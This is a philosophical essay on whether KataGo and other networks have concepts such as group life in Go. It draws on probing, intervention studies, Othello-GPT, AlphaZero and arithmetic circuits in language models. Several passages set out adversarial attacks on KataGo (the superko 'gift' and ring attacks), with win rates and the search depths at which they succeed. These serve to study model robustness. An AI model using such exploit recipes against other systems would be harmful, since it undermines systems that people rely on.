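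Players call this pattern "sending two, returning one". Without superko it doesn't harm White's attack, because the ordinary ko rule only stops a player from immediately recapturing a single stone that has just captured a single stone. White recaptures at B1, and Black is still dead. Even then, the pattern isn't a good idea. *A Curious Position*, a forum thread about a similar cycle under Japanese rules, which have no superko, points out that White loses one more prisoner than Black each cycle.

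A milder form of superko forbids a repeated position only if the same player is to move both times. In the corner above, White was to move the first time and Black would be to move the second time, so the milder rule allows the recapture. With the same stones on the board, Black's group therefore lives under one version of the rule and dies under the other.

The order of moves can change the result as well. Suppose White's single stone had started at A1, with B1 empty. Adding a second stone was a blunder in the first case, but here White has to do it, by playing B1. Otherwise Black would play there, capture the stone and live. After B1 the corner looks just as it did after the gift. Black again captures two stones by playing C1, and White takes one back by playing B1. The recapture is now legal even under the stricter rule, because White's remaining stone is at B1, not at A1 where it started.

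### Predictions that do not move

KataGo's network had what it needed to tell these cases apart. It had trained under superko rules, and its input includes the rules in force and a mark on any move that superko currently forbids. In the example, that mark appears only after Black has captured the two stones, so before then the network has to predict the ban. A person can avoid the problem by not offering the gift. Tseng and colleagues also find the move strange because it would not have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal.

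After learning of the attack, Wu checked the network's raw outputs on these positions and found that changing the repetition rule did not change the predictions. He concluded that the network had not learned that the rule mattered here. The value head and the policy head were both wrong, so the problem was not that the value head detected the danger and only the policy head missed it.

He again explains this by what is common in training. The version of the repetition rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes come up fairly often in real games, but usually after a different order of moves, when the recapture is legal and the shape is harmless, so the network may have learned that the shape is always harmless. Older networks misjudged the positions too, though the adversary could not beat them. It won no games against the 2022 network or the vision transformer,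 even when they had only four visits, so it had probably learned to set up the shape against one particular opponent.

This is closer than the rings to the kind of failure Evans had in mind, because the network combines the factors badly with many rings but here doesn't seem to combine them at all. It also seems to count against the network on Peacocke's account, because whether White can recapture decides whether White can capture the group, and the forecast should reflect that.

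But it is hard to say which concept the failure counts against. The constraint applies only to concepts the thinker has. KataGo could hardly beat professionals without handling ordinary kos, so its network must have learned something about repetition, but that might be only a rule about taking back single stones, which doesn't cover longer cycles. If so, the network lacks the concept of superko, rather than failing to combine it with the concept of life. A person who had never heard of superko would make the same mistake about the corner, and nobody would doubt that they knew what a living group was.

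We could test this by finding positions where superko decides something other than life, such as who gets the last useful move. If the network's forecasts responded to the rule there but not in the gift positions, the fault would be in combining the rule with life. If they never responded to longer cycles, the fault would be in its grasp of the rule. Wu reports only on the gift positions. After KataGo had trained on positions from the attack, the same adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits, but that doesn't show whether the network learned about the rule or just the shape.

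### Does search do the combining?

KataGo uses search as well as its network's predictions, and search handles the gift much better than it handles rings. Wu describes the error as a blind spot of two or three moves. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once the victim has more than 1,024 visits. The adversary had 600 visits to the victim's 512, but it did not win only because it searched further. In tests, this adversary and two others that work only against shallow search still won between 13% and 29% of games with no search of their own, and between 55% and 91% with 64 visits.

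Pelrine found the attack delicate when he tried it himself. He could make KataGo offer the gift quite easily when it wasn't searching, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The victim has to rate the gift highly enough to play it, yet not search the moves that follow. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, it will probably play one of those. Otherwise, its search will predict that the opponent accepts the gift, examine the next few moves, and find the danger. A ring attack avoids this difficulty because the attacker can put the capture further and further away.

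In the corner example, KataGo's search tries A1 for White and C1 for Black. The code's rule against repetition then removes B1 from White's legal moves, so White has to play elsewhere and Black connects at B1. The network now receives a board on which Black has two plain eyes, and can recognise that the group is alive. Search combines the code's rule with the network's judgement, and the right answer depends on both.

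If having a concept is an ability, it seems fair to give KataGo credit for that. The program that beats professionals includes the search, and people also work out difficult corners by playing moves through in their heads. Someone who takes concepts to be representations has a good reason to disagree, because no state of the network has to represent "alive because of superko". The search has already applied the superko rule by the time the network evaluates the group, so the network only has to answer the simpler question of whether a group with two eyes lives.

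That is a reasonable way to solve problems, but it works only if the search reaches the simpler question. It worked for the vision transformer's 11-by-11 ring, where the engine's estimate of White's chances fell from 79.9% at 512 visits to 6.5% at 2,048. For rings on a full-size board, even a billion visits were sometimes not enough.

Search also gives KataGo some of the independence that Camp asks for, because the network evaluates boards that nobody has played. But search reaches only boards that follow from the current one by legal moves under the current rules. When choosing a move, KataGo can't consider the same ring with one stone missing, or the same group under rules that allow repetition. A user can set up either case for it, while a player who wants to know why a ring died can imagine both without help.

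## Does finding a concept inside the network show that the system has it?

An engine's moves alone don't show how it arrived at them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of Maha, who is driving home by her usual route when her partner asks her to fetch the children from school. She has never driven to the school from there. If she comes home with the children, she may have followed a map, on her phone or in her head. She may also have tried one road after another, or turned right at every junction out of habit and happened to reach the school. If she comes home without them, she may still have had a map, but failed because it contained a mistake or the roads were closed.

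KataGo's wins and losses are ambiguous in the same way, so anyone who thinks concepts are representations will want to look inside the network. The usual tool is a probe.

### How a linear probe works

When KataGo's network evaluates a board, each layer produces a few hundred numbers for every point. A probe is a model trained to predict some property of the board from those numbers. To look for life, a researcher would collect boards with groups that experts agree are alive or dead, run the network on them, and record one layer's numbers at each group's stones. Averaging over the stones gives a single list for each group, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ.

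A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

```
s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + wₙhₙ + b

probability that the group is alive = 1 / (1 + e^(-s))
```

Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probability is close to 1 for as many living groups as possible and close to 0 for dead ones. The network itself doesn't change. Suppose a layer had only three numbers per group, and training produced weights of 2, −1 and 0, with a constant of −1.

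| Group | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | *s* | Probability alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 2 | 88% |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 27% |

The probe classifies A as alive and B as dead, and it ignores the third number. The researcher then tests the probe on groups outside its training set. If it gets most of them right, the layer's numbers carry some information about which groups are alive.

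### Why an accurate probe proves little

A successful probe may have computed the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. KataGo's early layers still contain the whole position in some form, so a sufficiently powerful probe could reconstruct the board from them and run Benson's procedure on it. It would correctly identify every unconditionally alive chain, even if KataGo itself computed nothing about life. Researchers mostly use small linear probes for this reason. Yetman argues that if such a simple program can extract the information, the much larger network presumably can too. But a simple probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing, because the network may store it in a form the probe can't read.

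Even a simple probe may just memorise its examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, when many researchers were using probes to look for parts of speech in language models. In what they called a control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word has which. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

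In Go, a researcher could take a few hundred corner shapes that each appear on many boards and label each shape by tossing a coin. The example calculation below uses invented figures.

| Probe | Accuracy on life | Accuracy on coin tosses | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 58% | 32 points |
| Large neural network | 95% | 91% | 4 points |

The larger probe's 95% accuracy is poor evidence about KataGo, and the linear probe's 90% is better, because the larger probe learns labels assigned by coin toss nearly as well as the real ones.

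Control tasks show when a probe is memorising, but not when it is reading something that only correlates with life. KataGo's input includes liberty counts, and groups with many liberties are more often alive. A probe that read only the liberty count would beat guessing, and its selectivity would be high because liberties don't help to predict the control task's random labels. Training the same probe directly on the network's input would expose this shortcut, but not one that relied on an eye count that the network had computed and that was wrong only for rings.

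Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann ran into this problem with language models. According to Yetman, they trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the internal states of Meta's LLaMA model, and the probes were right 72.2% to 97.3% of the time. When they inserted "not" into the statements, accuracy fell sharply, and some probes did worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some other feature that correlated with truth in the original statements.

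Yetman replies that indirect information can still be useful. Cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to patterns of light on the retina, and the brain uses their activity as information about objects. This is a fair point, but it depends on how the rest of the brain uses those cells, and a probe doesn't test for that kind of use in a network.

Researchers can at least narrow down what a state responds to. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish sensitivity from specificity, using a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was sensitive to the Golden Gate Bridge, since it became active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would have done the same, so Templeton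 and colleagues also checked for specificity. They found that the feature reached its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge and was at most weakly active for similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco.

An internal state that represents life in Go should be active for living groups of every kind, including the four-point row, a seki and the two-headed dragon. It should be inactive for dead groups that share the usual signs of life, such as a large group with many liberties but only one eye. A dead ring is a particularly good test of specificity because, on Wu's account, it has what the network treats as a sign of life.

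### From reading a state to changing it

A network may contain information that it doesn't use. Before he wrote KataGo, Wu trained networks to predict the moves of strong human players, and in one experiment he included the answer to every ladder in the network's input. The network then mostly handled ladders well, but in some test positions it still predicted running from a ladder that its input marked as working. A probe could have read the right answer from the early layers in those positions too. Wu suspected that the network had few examples of what to do there because strong players rarely get into such positions.

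To find out whether a network uses a state, researchers change the state and watch the output, as Du did with ladder breakers in Leela Zero. Networks often store a feature as a direction, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many numbers, so a common method is to add that pattern to the network's internal values. The network should then behave as if the feature were present. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude brought the bridge into conversations on any subject and described its own physical form as the bridge.

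The output has to change in a way that fits what the state supposedly represents. Yetman says that if a state carries information about parts of speech, damaging it should make a language model worse at grammar. If the model instead begins to confuse dogs with horses, the state does something else. In KataGo, changing a "life" state for one group from alive to dead should lower the network's estimate of the owner's chances of winning and make a defending move more likely, if a defence exists. It should have little effect on the network's evaluation of unconnected groups.

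A failed intervention is hard to interpret because the network may do the same job in two places, so changing one makes no visible difference. Repeating the experiment with different combinations of states can reveal this. A successful intervention may also be misleading, since the same numbers can carry information about two things at once. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding suggests checking whether probes for other properties still give the same readings after the change. For life, the obvious properties to check are liberties, eyes and who is winning.

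### What a state must do to represent something

Yetman combines these tests into four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a feature. In the case of life in KataGo, they would be:

1. The state carries information about which groups are alive.
2. KataGo is able to use that information.
3. Using it enables KataGo to behave robustly where life is at stake, meaning that the behaviour survives small changes in the situation.
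4. The state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

The information condition is easy to meet, while the conditions of robust behaviour and causal role are demanding. Yetman defines information as the reduction in uncertainty that comes from knowing the state, which is *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z*|*R*) for a feature *z* and a state *R*, where *H* measures uncertainty. If half of all groups are alive, the uncertainty about a group's status is 1 bit. If a state is on for 90% of living groups and 10% of dead ones, knowing whether it is on leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information. Any amount above zero is enough, so a liberty count would also meet the condition.

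According to Beckmann and Queloz, this recent work requires the system to use the state in a way that explains its success. Yetman's own condition is weaker, since it requires the state to influence what the system does but not to explain its success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map. So a state can still represent life even though KataGo loses the rings, provided that the state influences what KataGo does there.

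Another of Yetman's maps is even closer to KataGo's situation. It shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else wrongly, and a driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map. Rings almost never came up in KataGo's training games, so an internal state that was right about ordinary groups and wrong about rings would have worked almost perfectly.

Whether such a state represents life then depends on the range of situations in which its influence must be robust, and Yetman doesn't think there is a fixed answer. He discusses BERT, a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by checking whether the second used only words from the first. This rule worked on common test sets but failed on one that researchers had designed to defeat it. The rule is robust enough to explain BERT's good scores on the common sets, but its failures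 matter much more if we want to know how well BERT understands language.

By the same reasoning, a state that tracks life in ordinary games could explain how KataGo beats professionals. It would explain the ring games poorly, since "a count of eyes that goes wrong on loops" would predict KataGo's moves there better than "life". Meeting the four conditions wouldn't establish that KataGo has the concept, because Yetman deliberately leaves open whether representations of this kind are concepts. Beckmann and Queloz mention a further requirement, that there be a difference between applying a concept correctly and incorrectly, and think training may be enough to create that difference.

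### A board inside a language model

The best-known case in which researchers both read a network's internal state and changed it involves Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over any opposing discs they trap between their own. By Yetman's account, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on millions of games written only as lists of moves, such as "A4, E6, B3". The model received no rules and no picture of the board. At its best, it proposed legal moves 99.99% of the time. The team then trained it again on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. When tested on games that included those lines, it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time, so it could not have been relying on remembered games alone.

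Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty, and only non-linear probes succeeded. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked well if they classified each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the player about to move. The information was there in a simple form, but the first team had looked for it under different labels. A probe for life in Go could easily fail for the same reason. Leela Zero's input, for example, encodes stones as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, so "my group is alive" may be easier to find than "Black's group is alive".

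Nanda and colleagues then added a pattern to the model's internal values to change its record of one disc from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even though the list of moves it was given stayed the same. This is good evidence that the model uses its record of the board, whether it computes that record by one general rule or by many partial ones.

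They also found that late in a game, the model often chose its next move before it had finished computing the state of the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then. An internal state can therefore affect a network's moves in one phase of the game and barely matter in another. If an intervention showed that KataGo uses some internal state to judge ordinary corner groups, researchers would still need to repeat the intervention on rings.

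The position on an Othello board is also much simpler than group life in Go. It follows mechanically from the moves, so a program can generate any number of correct labels. Whether a Go group is alive depends on best play by both sides, and for the hardest groups nobody has reliable labels to train a probe on.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Chess has concepts that depend more on judgement. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing itself. Many of the probes' labels came from the handwritten evaluation code of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and covered concepts such as material and threats. The probes detected many human chess concepts, and the team traced which layers each one appeared in and when it formed during training.

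AlphaZero could not have copied these concepts from people, because it had never seen a human game. If a network can form human chess concepts without human examples, it would not be surprising for KataGo to form something like the concept of life. But the main evidence comes from probes, which leaves it uncertain whether the network uses these concepts and whether the probes detected them or only something correlated with them. Averaging results over ordinary positions would also hide a concept that failed on one rare kind of position.

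In research published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues started from the network instead of a human concept. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal values that distinguished the lines it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the directions that didn't seem to appear in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. The sample was small, and practice may account for some of the improvement, but the method has an advantage over an ordinary probe because people had to apply what they had learned to new positions.

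Something similar would be useful in Go. Researchers could find boards on which a candidate state for life is strongly active and ask strong players what the marked groups have in common. If the boards came only from ordinary games, the players would probably answer that the groups are alive, even if the state was a count of eyes. The players would notice the difference only if the boards also included rings.

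### KataGo's built-in forecast of ownership

KataGo already has something like a probe for life, an output that predicts which player will own each point. This output assigns a group's points to the group's own colour if it predicts the group will survive, and to the opponent's colour if it predicts the group will be lost. The labels come from the results of the training games, so they need no human judgement.

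A researcher adds an ordinary probe to a finished network, but KataGo's ownership output was there during training and helped to shape the layers beneath it. Its accurate forecasts therefore don't show that the network would have learned which player owns each point if it had been trained only to win. Wang and colleagues explain that KataGo has such extra outputs to speed up its learning. Their adversary had them too, so it could learn something useful even from the many games it lost early on.

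The output also forecasts what will happen, which is not quite the same as whether a group is alive. In *Predicted ownership heatmaps*, Wu (2019), posting as lightvector, explained an odd light spot beside one corner formation. KataGo rated a particular white move there highly, so the spot reflected the chance that White would play it and end up owning the point. Similarly, a group that its owner could save but would probably trade for something bigger may show up as lost, even though it is alive by definition.

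According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo doesn't use the ownership output when it plays. Altering those forecasts would therefore not change any of its moves, so the output fails Yetman's causal condition. The internal values that produce the output might still meet the condition, because the policy and value heads use the same layers. To test this, researchers would have to change those values inside the network, before the outputs separate.

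No published study appears to report what the ownership output shows on rings. The nearest evidence comes from the earlier attack, in which the adversary got KataGo to pass too soon. Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games against KataGo without search. After KataGo's last move, its network always put its chance of winning at 99.5% or higher, and on average predicted a win by 134.5 points. KataGo won three of the games, and was typically one move from losing by about 86 points. Its winning chance and score outputs were therefore both badly wrong in the same games. The adversary's own network forecast a win 98.6% of the time in these games, and the true rate was 98.8%, so a network can learn to judge such positions.

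Those games depended on scoring and passing, so they are only a rough guide to rings. Still, when KataGo forecasts an almost certain win with a doomed ring that covers much of the board, its ownership forecast very probably shows the ring as safe, because otherwise the two forecasts would differ by a hundred points or more. Such a difference would be an important discovery, since the network would contain the right answer but not use it. This would be easy to check, because the paired boards already exist and anyone can download the networks.

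### A territory map that nobody asked for

KataGo was trained to predict ownership, so a network trained without that task would give better evidence that something like life emerges naturally. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu describes a small network that he had trained only to predict the next move in human games, without any information about who won. When he viewed its internal values as pictures of the board, he found what he calls "a concept very recognizable to a Go player", related to predicted ownership or territory.

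His pictures come from a part of the network that computes 16 values for each point and then pools each of them over the whole board. One of the 16 was high in areas controlled by the player to move, and another in areas controlled by the opponent. A picture from a later version of the network also shows a white group in one corner as dead while its stones are still on the board, so it can't be just a map of where the stones are.

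It makes sense for such a map to form, because strong players don't waste moves on dead stones or safe territory, so identifying settled areas helps a network predict their moves. But Wu chose the examples by eye, and doesn't report how often the map is right or how changing it affects the predicted moves. When he trained a network without the pooling step, its predictions got worse, but that removed all 16 values at once. He also doesn't mention rings, which would have been rare in the network's human games.

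Pictures can also miss information that the network stores in a less natural way. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports that Leela Zero uses checkerboard patterns to store information about who is winning, and the top edge of the board to store information about whether to pass. Nobody would recognise either as a concept by looking at a picture. Du found them by studying the weights that connect the last layers to the outputs.

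### Two channels at layer 26

Wang and colleagues came closest to looking for the ring error inside KataGo. They compared nine versions of one network, saved at roughly equal intervals. Four came before the version they had mainly attacked and four came after it, and the last two had received some training on rings. They ran all nine without search on a ring from a real game and recorded the internal values at each of more than 40 layers.

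They first measured how far each version's values differed from those of the version they had attacked. All the versions were similar up to about layer 11. The most recent version then diverged, slightly at first and much more from around layers 21 and 22. When the team averaged the values within each channel, both versions that had trained on rings separated from the others after layer 21. Ordinary training over similar periods had changed the network's response to this board much less. Learning about rings seems to have mainly altered the later layers.

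At layer 26, two of the 256 channels, which Wang and colleagues label M4 and K15, stood out. In these channels, the version with the most ring training differed from the attacked version over the whole board. The team then compared the attacked version's values on the paired boards, where a small change breaks the ring. The same two channels changed most, both for the ring from the real game and for one the team had constructed. They also changed for a living ring, but less. In a control pair, where the loop was already broken and only an irrelevant stone moved, the two channels showed nothing unusual.

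The control shows that the channels don't respond to every small change. But it is only one pair, so it is weak evidence of specificity, and it rules out only a response to irrelevant changes. The channels might respond to anything that changes how the network evaluates the game, and rings are one example.

If the two channels carried the network's estimate of who is winning, that would also explain everything the team observed. Such an estimate concerns the whole board, so it could well appear at every point. Breaking a dead ring greatly changed the network's evaluation, so it should have a large effect on these channels. Breaking a living ring should change them less, because the group is safe either way, whereas a simple loop detector should respond equally strongly to both breaks. Training on rings would change the estimate too. The sign of the values also depended on whose turn it was,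 as expected if the estimate is made from the point of view of the player to move.

Wang and colleagues warn that the two channels in layer 26 "may not be the root cause" and may only be where the effect is strongest, because the differences begin in earlier layers. They suggest the channels as a place to intervene, but report no interventions.

Two further experiments would help determine what the channels encode. One is to run the network on boards where an ordinary group dies and there is no loop, and see whether M4 and K15 change as much. If they do, they aren't specific to rings. The other is to copy their values from the broken-ring board to the closed-ring board, as Du did with ladder breakers. If the network then evaluated the ring correctly, the channels would be part of how it produces that evaluation. That still wouldn't show that they represent life, because changing an estimate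 of who is winning would have the same effect.

### When a probe is right about everything except rings

A probe for life trained on KataGo might do well on ordinary groups and pass its control task, yet class doomed rings as safe. The fault might lie in the probe, because training on ordinary groups could have led it to rely on a count of eyes when the same layer held a better indication of life. To check, a researcher could add some rings to the probe's training data and test it on other kinds of ring. The test would need both living and dead rings, because otherwise the probe could succeed by learning to class all rings as dead, as KataGo did for a while.

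KataGo's own behaviour also helps to interpret the probe. The table covers rings that will die unless their owner defends them now.

| Probe's reading | KataGo's play | What the probe has probably found |
|---|---|---|
| In danger | Leaves the ring undefended | Information that KataGo has but doesn't use here |
| Safe | Leaves the ring undefended | A state that guides KataGo's play, or something that goes with it |
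| Safe | Defends the ring | A correlate of life that KataGo doesn't rely on here |

From what we know of the lost games, it seems most likely that the probe would read the ring as safe and KataGo would leave it undefended. If interventions then confirmed that the state the probe reads guides KataGo's play, the probe would have found the right part of the network, and its mistakes about rings would reflect KataGo's own. But its accuracy on ordinary groups would not show that KataGo represents life, since a state that represented "has at least two eyes, counted by relay" would give the same readings on nearly all of them.

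One experiment could separate these possibilities better than any accuracy score. If Wu is right that the network counts a ring's single eye twice, some internal state should hold the count. Researchers could find that state in ordinary groups, then correct it from two eyes to one in a ring. If the network then treated rings of many shapes as being in danger, the mistake would lie in the count, and there would be good reason to think that the state holding the conclusion the network draws from the count represents life. If the correction changed nothing, or worked only for a few shapes, the network would more likely have learned to treat certain walls of stones as safe, and the probe would have been detecting a correlate of life.

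## What separates a concept from a large set of good rules of thumb?

Researchers who looked inside KataGo for a count of eyes might instead find that the network adds up the results of dozens of partial rules, each right about some groups. Some would conclude that KataGo never had the concept of life. Others would ask whether a concept is anything more than a good enough set of rules.

Having a concept seems to require more than accuracy. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. A similar table for Go could list every legal position, about 2 × 10^170 of them, and mark each group alive or dead. Nobody could build it, but it would never misjudge a ring or a seki. Still, few people would say it had a concept, because only the mark connects one living group with another.

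People have proposed several ways to distinguish such a table from a concept. A system with a concept might have to handle all the cases with one state or procedure (unification), or with something shorter to describe than the list of cases (compression). Its judgements might have to depend on what makes the classification true, or it might have to apply the same standard in every task that involves the concept. The relay that Wu suspects KataGo uses, in which each stone passes a running count of liberties or eyes to its neighbours, meets some of these requirements but not others.

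### One procedure for a whole table

Arithmetic offers the clearest contrast because nobody disputes the right answers. Modular addition is addition on a loop. With a modulus of 113, counting goes from 112 back to 0, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, giving it only the pairs and their answers.

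Within about 1,400 passes through these examples, the network had memorised them, but it did badly on other pairs. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues found from its weights and internal values that it had learned to add by representing each number as a rotation around a circle.

1. The network represents a number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), its position on the circle. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and *k* is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle.
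2. It combines the positions of *a* and *b* with the formulas for adding angles:

```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) - sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
```

3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.
4. It does this for five values of *k*, adds the scores, and picks the answer with the highest total.

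Rotating around the circle performs the modular reduction, because 126 steps end in the same place as 13. The table shows some scores for 55 + 71, with all five circles weighted equally for simplicity.

| Possible answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
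| 29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

On the first circle alone, 29 looks almost as good as 13. Over all five, no wrong answer scores higher than 2.6.

To check that the network relied on this procedure, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five slightly improved them.

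The network shows unification, since one formula with five settings covers every pair. It also shows compression, because what its weights compute has a short description. The network itself is large. Going by the layer sizes that Nanda and colleagues give, it has more than 200,000 adjustable weights, far more than the addition table has entries. Training penalised large weights, which favoured the short description because the rotation procedure needed less weight than the memorised answers. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks didn't generalise to new pairs.

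The number of procedures we count in a network also depends on how closely we look. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later findings that networks can learn other methods for the same task, including one called "pizza", and can run several in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different versions. We could likewise count five circles as five procedures or as one.

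Wu's relay does well on both unification and compression. It applies the same step at every stone, for chains of any size anywhere on the board. The relay is much shorter than a list of chains with their liberties, and probably shorter than a procedure that counts correctly. The short procedure for modular addition was right about every pair, but a short procedure for Go can win nearly every game and still be wrong about rings, so pressure towards compression may have helped produce the mistake.

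### Addition by many partial rules

Language models learn ordinary arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and some of them do it quite differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, solve two-number problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find out which parts of the model mattered, they replaced some of its internal values with values from other problems. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and later layer were enough to produce the right answers.

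Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Others respond to patterns such as a number in the problem falling within a certain range. Adding two invented rules shows how such rules could produce 158. The first favours answers that end in 8, because 16 − 8 is 8. Together with the 150 to 180 rule, it favours 158, 168 and 178. The second applies when the first number is near 230 and the second is near 70, and favours answers near 160. The answer 158 then has the highest total score, although no neuron has subtracted anything.

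Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind. The match was often loose, since they counted a neuron if the sums that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule predicts. They also chose sums that the model had answered correctly, so these measurements describe how it succeeds. To test whether a model also used a more general method, they took versions of it saved during training and disabled a few of the rules relevant to each sum. Accuracy fell sharply at every stage, which they think makes a separate algorithm unlikely.

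Both networks add up scores from many sources, but in the modular network a single formula generates all the circles. Someone who understood four of them could work out what the fifth does from its frequency. In Llama, knowing that one neuron favours results between 150 and 180 tells us almost nothing about what the next one does. Llama's rules also seem to be specific to each operation, since roughly 45% of the important neurons for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division matter for only one of them.

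### Addition in later models

Beckmann and Queloz describe work published in 2025 in which researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, and found that it uses a mixture of methods. One pathway estimated the sum at about 92. Others worked out its ending, including one that found that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. The pathways for the ending resemble part of the method taught in schools, while the estimate is more like a rule of thumb.

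*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can also have a single procedure that is only approximately right. The study examined the open model Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to estimate the carry into each column before it has written the columns to the right. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, with some random error, and then rounds down.

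The proposed formula adds to each column a tenth of the total of the column to its right, a hundredth of the total of the one after that, and so on. In 142 + 233 + 324, the tens and units columns each total 9, so the hundreds column receives 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, and the correct carry is 0. A slight overestimate would push that amount past 1 and turn the right answer, 699, into 799. The model's mistakes were concentrated in sums like this, where the amount added is close to a whole number, as we would expect if it used this formula.

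If Wen and colleagues are right, the model uses one quantity for every carry, so its method is more unified than Llama's collection of rules. But the method is unreliable for a recognisable class of sums, much as the relay is for loops. The evidence for the proposal is mainly how the model's values are arranged in its last layer, and the proposal may not apply to larger models.

Researchers have also found the rotation method in a different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained on pictures of numbers learned to do modular addition with the same trigonometric identities. These findings don't show how the strongest language models of 2026 add, and outside researchers can't trace the procedure because the models' makers don't release the weights.

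### Local rules behind a board and a map

Othello-GPT is a language model with an internal record of the board that researchers could read and change. It appears to compute that record from many local rules, so it is a less clear case of unification than it first seems. Beckmann and Queloz cite 2024 work by Lin and colleagues, which found one rule that updates certain squares only when a player has just moved at A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network recognise particular patterns that make a move legal. Some neurons track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are more common late in the game, such as those at the edge.

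"Unification" can mean having a single procedure or having a single record. Othello-GPT may have no single procedure for working out the board, but its local rules contribute to one record, and its choice of moves depends on that record. Similarly, Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, distinguishes the representation that a person uses in thought from the varied store of information it gives access to, only a small part of which becomes active on each occasion. On this view, a concept can draw on any number of partial rules, provided that the thinker has one representation through which to use them. Shea is writing about human deliberation, which KataGo doesn't engage in, but KataGo could judge groups by many rules and still be unified in this sense if the rules all fed a single state that its policy and value heads used.

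Good rules of thumb sometimes don't add up to a coherent whole. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' predictions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets. When forced to take small detours, the networks often failed to give working directions.

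Their measures make the idea of unification testable. If two routes end at the same junction, the network should allow the same continuations from both, because how the taxi got there makes no difference. If two routes end at different junctions, the network should distinguish them. A network can propose legal turns nearly every time and still fail both requirements.

The paired Go boards, where a small change breaks a ring, work in much the same way. KataGo does badly on them, but a single relay would fail on the same pairs, so the failures don't show that KataGo uses local rules.

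### Getting the answer for the right reason

A judgement is sensitive to the facts that make it true if it changes when those facts change and stays the same otherwise. The rotation procedure meets this condition because turning *a* steps and then *b* steps around a loop of 113 positions is the same as adding *a* and *b* modulo 113. Benson's procedure also meets it, but only for the few groups it covers.

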